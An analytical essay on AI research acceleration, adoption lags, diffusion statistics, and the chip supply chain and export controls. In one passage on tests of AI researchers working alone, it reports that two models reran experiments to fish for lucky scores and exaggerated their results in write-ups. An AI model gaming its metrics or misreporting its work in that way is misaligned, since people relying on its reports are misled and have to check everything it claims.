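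METR's assessment covers one company, so it can't show whether followers sped up too. But if Anthropic had kept the whole speed-up to itself for a year, a four-month lag should have grown to about eight months. In early December, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public models. Either followers got much of the speed-up, or Anthropic's unreleased models are further ahead than its public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models matter because the acceleration is much clearer when they are included. Leaders can also run the same model on far more chips than most of their customers can, so selling a model doesn't give those customers its full benefit.

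### AI researchers working alone

In two tests, AI was still a poor researcher without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first, in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human-designed method, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper that introduced the human-designed method.

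On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training. At similar training times it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both exaggerated their results in their write-ups, so a person would have to check everything they reported.

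GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 couldn't match the human method's results, even though they had probably seen the paper describing it in training. Fable 5 couldn't match them either, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. This was only one method, but it suggests that a follower can't yet count on an AI agent to get the full benefit of a leader's published paper.

In the second test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the open-ended central questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The researchers who had written the papers graded the agent's two answers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and firmly rejected both.

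The agent did all the engineering without help, but its judgement was much worse. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on tiny datasets, and stopped with more than half the budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised a study's design, the agent mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

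The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study, and its results suit their case for slow absorption. But the agent's own reviews matched the human graders' verdict, and none recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision.

### Poor researchers can be fast assistants

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because METR measured people and AI working together. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 70 go to writing code and running experiments and 30 to choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 37 hours and the team is 2.7 times as fast. If checking the AI's work adds 10 hours, the team is still 2.1 times as fast. The same AI would fail at the whole project on its own, because it can't do the other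 30 hours of work.

METR's findings fit this explanation. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although they saw "signs of life". The index also covers the kind of work AI does best. Kirgis and colleagues list several well-defined research tasks on which agents beat human experts, such as making a small language model train faster. Anthropic may also have used better models internally than those in the two tests.

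It is less clear how much faster individual researchers have become. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a personal analysis, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### Whether compute limits research

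More AI researchers may not help much if they all have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research depends on labour L and compute C, with equal weights, a standard formula is

output = (½L^r + ½C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Both inputs start at 1. If compute stays at 1, the formula becomes ((L^r + 1)/2)^(1/r), or the square root of L when σ is 1. The table shows how much research output rises as labour increases.

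| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Published estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1. In a 2025 study, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in two ways, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They got about 2.6 from one version of their analysis, which would mean that AI labour could greatly speed up research, and about zero from the other, which would mean that extra labour adds almost nothing.

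The two versions give different results because they measure compute differently. The first uses raw computation, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if the two can easily replace each other. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, yet companies did not replace them with more researchers. The disagreement is largely about whether companies can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model. Neither estimate is very secure, because the data cover only four companies.

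Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the elasticity σ is 1 and works backwards from METR's result. AI progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If methods once supplied half of it and compute growth hasn't changed, methods must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. At this elasticity, output rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied research labour by 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because the easiest ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

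If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour could make methods improve three times as fast unless compute also grew faster. METR's result is therefore some evidence against a very low elasticity, if AI really caused the acceleration. But AI can also make existing chips do more, which weakens this evidence. For example, participants in METR's pilot made a training script run faster, and the time saved could go to more experiments.

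The elasticity matters even more for a follower with few chips. Suppose the leader and the follower both have 100 units of research labour, but the follower has only a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower produces 88% as much research as the leader if σ is 2, but only 10% as much if σ is 0.5. But AI researchers also need chips. If the follower can run only a tenth as many AI researchers as the leader, it produces a tenth as much research whatever the elasticity is.

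### How much of the speed-up the leader keeps

In Sytsma's RAND model, a lead always grows if better technology widens the technology gap by itself. The highest value Sytsma allows for this self-reinforcement, λx, comes from multiplying four numbers:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the speed-up that stays with the leader | 0.25 | Assumed |
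| Share of software progress that counts towards general technology | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Speed of software progress after AI automates the research | 4 times | Scenarios that range from 3 to 6 times |
| Present software progress per year, as a logarithm | 1.4 | An estimate that its effect equals doubling compute every six months |

Only the 1.4 is based on measured progress. Sytsma defends the 0.5 with research that attributes 40% to 60% of AI progress to better algorithms. But that range is the share of AI progress that comes from software, not the share of software progress that matters to the wider economy.

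Changing any one of these numbers changes the result a lot. Replacing 4 with 2, based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace doubled, cuts the maximum from 0.53 to 0.18. Since METR's estimate covers all progress and not just software, Cotra's 2.5 to 3 may be a better replacement, and gives a maximum of 0.26 to 0.35. With a maximum of 0.18, 37% of Sytsma's simulations, instead of 62.5%, would have assumed self-reinforcing technology.

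The share of the speed-up that stays with the leader is the most important unknown. If it were 5% instead of 25%, the maximum would be about 0.1, and the technology gap would take seven years to double by itself instead of 1.4. If followers eventually got the whole speed-up, the value would be zero. Nobody has measured this share, but the short public lags suggest it could be low.

The model also doesn't apply the number as calculated. In the calculation, the logarithm of the technology ratio grows by a fixed 0.53 each year, but the model sets each year's growth at 0.5 times the existing gap. A leader that is about 10% ahead then gains only 0.05 a year, while one that is a hundred times ahead gains 2.3. This is right only if the leader's research advantage grows in proportion to the gap, and the calculation gives no evidence that it does.

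### Spending a lead on safety

A leading company can choose not to use its full advantage to extend its lead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly slows the feedback between one model and the next.

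Anthropic's six-week training delay is about half as long as the three-month lag of the best open-weight models, and it could be longer than Anthropic's lead over a close rival such as OpenAI. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use the resulting discoveries once training starts. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, the delay reduces Anthropic's lead very little and gives everyone else very little extra time to prepare.

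## How long adoption takes

An AI company can start using a new model the day training ends. Everyone else takes longer, and that delay affects whether a lead in models becomes a lead in production. Economists have measured such delays for many older technologies, and their results are a rough guide to AI.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of people or firms using a technology usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Zvi Griliches found this S-shaped pattern in 1957 in American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve,

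share of adopters = L / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where t is the year, L is the ceiling that adoption eventually reaches, m is the year it gets halfway there, and b is the steepness of the curve.

Adoption may follow an S-curve because people learn about a technology from those who already use it. If the ceiling is 100%, the share grows by about b × share × (1 − share) a year, where b sets the speed of adoption. With b at 0.4, the share grows by 3.6 percentage points a year when 10% have the technology, 10 points when half do, and 3.6 points again at 90%. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again when few people are left to persuade. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/b years, or 11 years if b is 0.4. Another possible explanation, which produces much the same curve, is that the firms that gain most buy at once while the rest wait for the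 price to fall.

Early adoption figures are a poor guide to how many people will eventually use a technology. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its release, and 30% about six months after that. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100% would have passed 90% around the middle of 2026. Microsoft put American use of any generative AI at only 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The extrapolation was clearly far too high, although the two estimates use different methods and so don't show that growth had almost stopped.

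### From counting adopters to measuring lags

Fitting a logistic curve requires knowing what share of potential adopters have adopted a technology. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes three problems with this measure. Researchers have to decide who counts as a potential adopter, and that group can grow as the technology improves. The measure also ignores how much each adopter uses the technology. In textiles, for example, the number of spindles each worker operated explained differences in productivity between countries. Finally, calculating the share requires detailed data on individual firms or households, which few countries have.

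Comin and Hobijn therefore mostly collected national totals, such as the number of mobile phones or the tonnes of steel made in a particular kind of furnace. Their dataset covers 104 technologies in 161 countries. But a total depends both on how long ago a technology arrived and on how heavily people use it. To separate the two, economists can use the fact that growth slows down after a technology arrives. A simplified version of the model is

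log of use = level + trend + ln(years since arrival).

The last term adds about 1/n to the yearly growth rate n years after a technology arrives, which is 50 percentage points after two years and 5 after twenty. So if the number of telephones is growing 50 points faster than the trend in one country and 5 points faster in another, telephones probably arrived about two years ago in the first and twenty years ago in the second. The level measures how intensively a country uses the technology. If two countries got telephones in the same year, the one with the lower level has fewer of them every year afterwards.

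The lags are therefore estimated from the shape of each country's adoption curve, and some are clearly wrong. In its 2026 study, WIPO accepted estimates that put a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention. Even with that allowance, only 1,275 of its 2,233 country-technology pairs gave a plausible and reasonably precise lag.

### Faster arrival, unequal use

WIPO's study covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. On average, a technology reached a country 41 years after its invention, but newer ones generally arrived much sooner. The table also gives the average intensity of use, with advanced economies set at 100%.

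| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 years | 86% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 76% |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years | 99% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
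| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 years | 110% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

Differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28%. Solar power and electric cars are much newer than electricity, but they needed factories, charging stations or new grid connections and took decades to arrive.

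WIPO reports that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but the true figure in its data is probably lower. The 53% seems to be an average of all 1,275 estimates, including 347 for the advanced economies themselves, which average 100% by construction. Without those, the average for developing economies is about 43%, close to the 44% in one of WIPO's regressions. The intensity figures in the table have the same flaw, so most of them understate the gap.

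Among technologies invented before 1990, this gap in use was wider for later inventions, even though developing economies were getting new technologies sooner. Their relative use was about 0.29% lower for each year later a technology was invented, or about a quarter lower over a century.

### The forecast for a technology invented in 2022

WIPO's regressions can give a rough forecast for a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release. For all countries and technologies, the fitted line is

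ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820).

For a technology invented in 2022, this gives a lag of e^(4.350 − 2.242), or about 8.2 years. The line for technologies invented after 1990 has a constant of 11.96 and a much steeper slope of −0.0570, and gives about 1.6 years. The lag halves with each 62-year step in invention date in the full sample, and with each 12-year step in the post-1990 sample.

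| Technologies in the regression | All countries | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2 years | 10.0 years | 8.0 years |
| Invented before 1990 | 10.9 years | 11.6 years | 11.9 years |
| Invented after 1990 | 1.6 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |

The top row is suspect because it shows developing economies getting the technology two years before advanced ones. Lags fell faster in developing economies because lags there were much longer to begin with. If both trends continue unchanged, they cross for technologies invented around 1980, and developing economies adopt first after that. Nothing in the history of these technologies suggests that this reversal happens.

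The post-1990 forecast is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G, with 90 observations, just 12 of them from advanced economies. Its trend mostly reflects how quickly phone companies upgraded their equipment, so it may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, and an even worse one for robots.

WIPO also counts everyone who lives within range of a mobile network as using it, whether or not they own a phone. This makes the lags look shorter and weakens the evidence for the study's most encouraging result, that poorer countries have started to catch up in intensity of use. The reversal after 1990 comes entirely from coverage by these three networks. Intensity was only 50% for personal computers and 44% for the internet. The dataset behind those two figures ends in 2003, so poorer countries may have narrowed the gap since then, but network coverage isn't evidence that they did. Wind power is better evidence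 of catching up, because WIPO measures the electricity generated.

The choice of invention date can change an adoption lag by decades. WIPO dates 4G from its first commercial service, in Norway, but electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Carmakers were selling electric cars around 1900, and counting from then would give a lag of about 110 years. For AI, Epoch AI considers counting from GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT, which would add about two years to any lag.

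Finally, WIPO chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries eventually adopted widely. A technology that never left its home country would have no lag to measure. The averages therefore show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

ChatGPT spread faster than both forecasts, with people in nearly every country trying it within days. It needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection, which billions already had. AI that needs new machines or buildings will probably take longer. The 23 to 56 years for wind power, electric cars and solar power may be a better guide than the time for 4G.

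### What makes a technology spread faster

How fast a technology spreads once it has arrived depends partly on what kind of technology it is. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) fitted logistic curves to HATCH, a dataset on the historical adoption of technologies, and kept 1,750 curves that fitted well, covering 112 technologies. The median technology took 27.5 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The earliest, commercialised in 1743, took 44 years, and the latest, from 2011, took 7.2 years.

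Technologies have spread faster when they were small, cheap, simple and standardised, used little material for their price, wore out quickly, and didn't have to replace something else. A chatbot has most of these traits, while an industrial robot that a specialist has to adapt to each factory has very few.

No combination of these traits that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32% of the differences in speed. A government's ability to carry out its policies explained only about 2% by itself, and national spending on research had no significant effect.

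The measure of speed is also relative to each technology's own highest level of adoption, so one that goes from nothing to 20% of households in five years and stops there counts as faster than one that reaches 95% in fifteen. HATCH leaves out technologies that never reached the market, and its older technologies may have been more radical and complex than its newer ones, which could exaggerate the acceleration.

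### How many people and firms use AI

People started using AI much faster than they did earlier technologies. Extrapolating from household goods such as telephones and microwaves, Epoch AI estimated that a technology from 2022 should take about eight years to reach 10% of American users. ChatGPT took less than two. Even measured from GPT-3's release in 2020, adoption took only about half the expected time.

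Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first. If the share kept rising by one percentage point a quarter, it would take almost eight more years to reach half. Growth could speed up, as it does in the middle of an S-curve, or the share could level off well below half.

These estimates come from anonymised usage data from Microsoft's products, which Misra, Wang and colleagues scale up in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) to cover people who use other devices. The figures are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Microsoft has limited coverage, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

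Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The United States Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use it. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of firms using it rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to 17.3%.

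By December 2026 a quarter of businesses used AI, according to Census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Use had grown about threefold since 2024, rising about 2.2-fold under the old survey question and then 1.4-fold under the new one. The reported share rose more than fivefold, from 4.6% in 2024, because the wording of the question also changed.

A count of firms also gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a company with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey said they used generative AI for work. Some of the difference may come from who answered each survey. But many employees probably use AI at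 firms that don't report using it, perhaps because the person who filled in the form didn't know about it.

Firms seem to have become good at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecast in late 2025 was much closer. More than a fifth of firms predicted that they would be using AI six months later, and the actual share was slightly above 21%, according to TechInformed's summary of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Nothing in these surveys so far suggests that most firms are about to adopt AI all at once.

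### How much they use it

Many people who use AI at work use it only occasionally. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. The share of employed Americans who used a computer at work rose from 25% in 1984 to 50% in 1997. AI reached a similar share less than four years after ChatGPT's release, though that share includes people who use it only a few times a year.

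The effect on profits has been slower to appear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Profits may understate the gains from AI, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same software, competition may push prices down and pass the savings to customers. Even so, a flat share is hard to reconcile with rapid change across most companies.

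The amount of text that AI models process has grown much faster than the number of people using them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the company's token volume had grown 50-fold in less than a year. The number of ChatGPT users had grown only 2.5- to 3-fold, so the volume per user may have grown up to 20-fold. Yet in Pew Research Center surveys, Americans reported little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often they interacted with AI.

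Both could be true, because tokens measure how much work the AI does, while surveys measure how often people ask for it. One request to an agent can use as many tokens as hundreds of short questions. The amount of work is more relevant to the economic models described earlier, in which AI adds to a country's labour force. But token counts are a poor measure of value, since an AI can produce many useless tokens.

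Intensive use of AI is easiest to see in software development. Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing site GitHub, reports that developers there accepted about 83,000 code changes associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase in ten months. But software is unusually easy for AI to take on, so adoption will probably be slower in most other occupations.

Firms that already use AI can adopt new models quickly. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through its programming interface moved to the latest model within two months of release. A firm that has connected AI to its software can often switch models by changing a setting, although a much more capable model may give it reason to reorganise again. So a lead of a few months in models can matter to firms that already use AI, even if others take years to start.

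### Are poorer countries catching up?

Generative AI reached poorer countries almost immediately. The United States accounted for more than 70% of worldwide traffic to generative AI services at launch, but about 25% a month later. WIPO notes that India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico have since used these services far more than expected for their income levels.

Microsoft's regional figures, which divide the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South, are less encouraging.

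| Period | North | South | Gap | South relative to North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 56% |

Microsoft describes the divide between the Global North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use has grown at nearly the same rate in both regions, so the ratio between them has hardly changed.

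The same figures give a rough estimate of the usage lag. The North's share grew by 5.9 points in a little over a year. If it had also grown at that pace before 2025, it would have passed the South's present level around the end of 2023, which puts the South about two and a half years behind. That is much shorter than the decades-long lags for older technologies, but ChatGPT was only three and a half years old, so no country could yet be 40 years behind.

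Part of the gap comes from internet access, which 90% of people have in the North and 66% in the South. Among people online, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in the first quarter. If the South had the North's internet access and still 23% of its internet users used AI, about 21% of its people would have used AI that quarter instead of 15.4%, which would have closed nearly half the gap. Skills probably account for some of the rest, since 70% of people in the North have basic digital skills and only 48% in the South.

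Better support for local languages can speed adoption. South Korea had the largest rise in the share of people using AI in the second quarter, from 37.1% to 40.6%, and Microsoft attributes an earlier surge there partly to a model that was much better at Korean. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share grew by 32% in Mongolia and 31% in Laos, compared with 20% in the Global North. Some poorer countries are therefore catching up, even though the Global South as a whole is not.

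A steady ratio of 56% could mean that the South is following the same curve a few years late and will eventually catch up. It could also mean that the South is heading for a lower ceiling. If the North levelled off at 80% and the ratio held, the South would level off at about 45%. The two curves look almost the same this early. People in poorer countries may also do less with AI once they have it, as happened with personal computers and the internet, but Microsoft's figures only count users, so they can't show whether that is happening again.

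## Chips and the money to buy them

Every new AI user adds to the demand for chips. A company like Moonshot AI can give away its model's parameters, but whoever runs the model still needs chips to hold it in memory and compute each answer.

### What it costs to run a free model

Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, one of the best AI chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $40,000, by Epoch AI's estimate. Loading the model therefore takes five chips, which cost about $200,000. The chips also have to store working data for every conversation in progress. If that takes 5 gigabytes per user and memory is the only limit, eight chips can hold the model and serve about 180 users at once. Serving a million people at once would then take about 44,000 chips, which would cost nearly $1.8 billion.

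Large operators need fewer chips per user. If a company connects 72 chips, as Nvidia does in one of its racks, the chips can share one copy of the model and serve about 3,900 people. At that rate, a million users need about 19,000 chips. A company that uses an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it, but still pays more per user if it has few chips.

Serving users also takes a lot of leading AI companies' compute. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between serving them and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

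### From design to server

Nvidia designs chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on thin discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC uses lithography machines, which print circuits with light. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked so that they can supply data very quickly. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a layer of silicon with dense wiring, a packaging process called CoWoS. Other companies build the finished chips into servers.

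| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia probably sells over half of new AI computing power | About two years between major Nvidia designs |
| Lithography machines | ASML | The only maker of EUV machines | Usually a year or more from order to delivery |
| Processors | TSMC | Makes nearly all leading AI processors outside China | Usually two years or more for a new factory |
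| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | These three make nearly all HBM outside China | Usually two years or more for a new factory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Packages nearly all leading AI chips outside China | At least seven to nine months for equipment |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and others | Several large competitors | Weeks or months to install delivered servers |

### Memory is the tightest step

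Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by year-end. Its monthly packaging output could reach at least 200,000 wafers in 2027, according to market rumours reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

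HBM became scarce as packaging capacity grew, partly because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and the B300 has 288, so the same supply of memory is enough for about half as many B300s as H200s. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four largest American designers spent on chip components.

The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix says the memory shortage could last through 2030, and its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year, according to *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026). The company has an interest in predicting a long shortage, but its accounts support the claim that supply is tight now. Its operating profit was about 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Customers had signed long-term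 agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Other steps are nearly as constrained. TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes were in short supply in September, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of advanced processor production in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. This will get harder as AI takes a larger share. In December the chip designer Broadcom was short of optical components and circuit boards as well as wafers, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

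Relieving one shortage may therefore not help much. If there is enough memory for 100 chips, packaging for 110 and processors for 115, doubling the memory supply adds only 10 chips.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The shortage exists because demand has grown even faster.

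### Who has the compute

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (from 2022) that would have the same peak computing speed. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI chips, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). But much of this capacity runs search and advertising, or goes to cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute.

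The next table gives the compute that five developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

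The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and Epoch AI has to infer the numbers from electricity use, spending and data centres (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). The ranking may also have changed since then, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the start of the year.

The United States has received 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Estimates for China vary depending on whether they include smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, raises China's share to about 8%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute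 Does China Have?* also counts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

### How the export controls work

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence for chips above certain performance thresholds. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Separate controls cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines that make chips.

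US export rules for AI chips have both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a plan to require export licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the plan. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there, as McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The licensing policy requires evidence that these exports won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

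A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

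The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It also makes it harder for Chinese companies to order AI chips from TSMC or Samsung through front companies.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Smuggled chips are a small share of the world's compute but a large share of China's. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

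On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Senators asked repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them to China, but didn't get a number. McGuire (2026) recounts in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023 with no customers and almost no money. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars, and bought chips worth billions. Nvidia reportedly put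 Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it.

In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone, which seems right because a chip can change hands several times after Nvidia sells it. Chinese firms also have a legal route to AI chips, since, according to McGuire, American rules don't stop companies from selling to them inside the United States.

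### Whether the controls slowed China

The best evidence that the controls work is how few AI chips China can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because these chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, they would provide only 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

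Memory limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI estimates where it gets the memory for this year's chips:

| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory used in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
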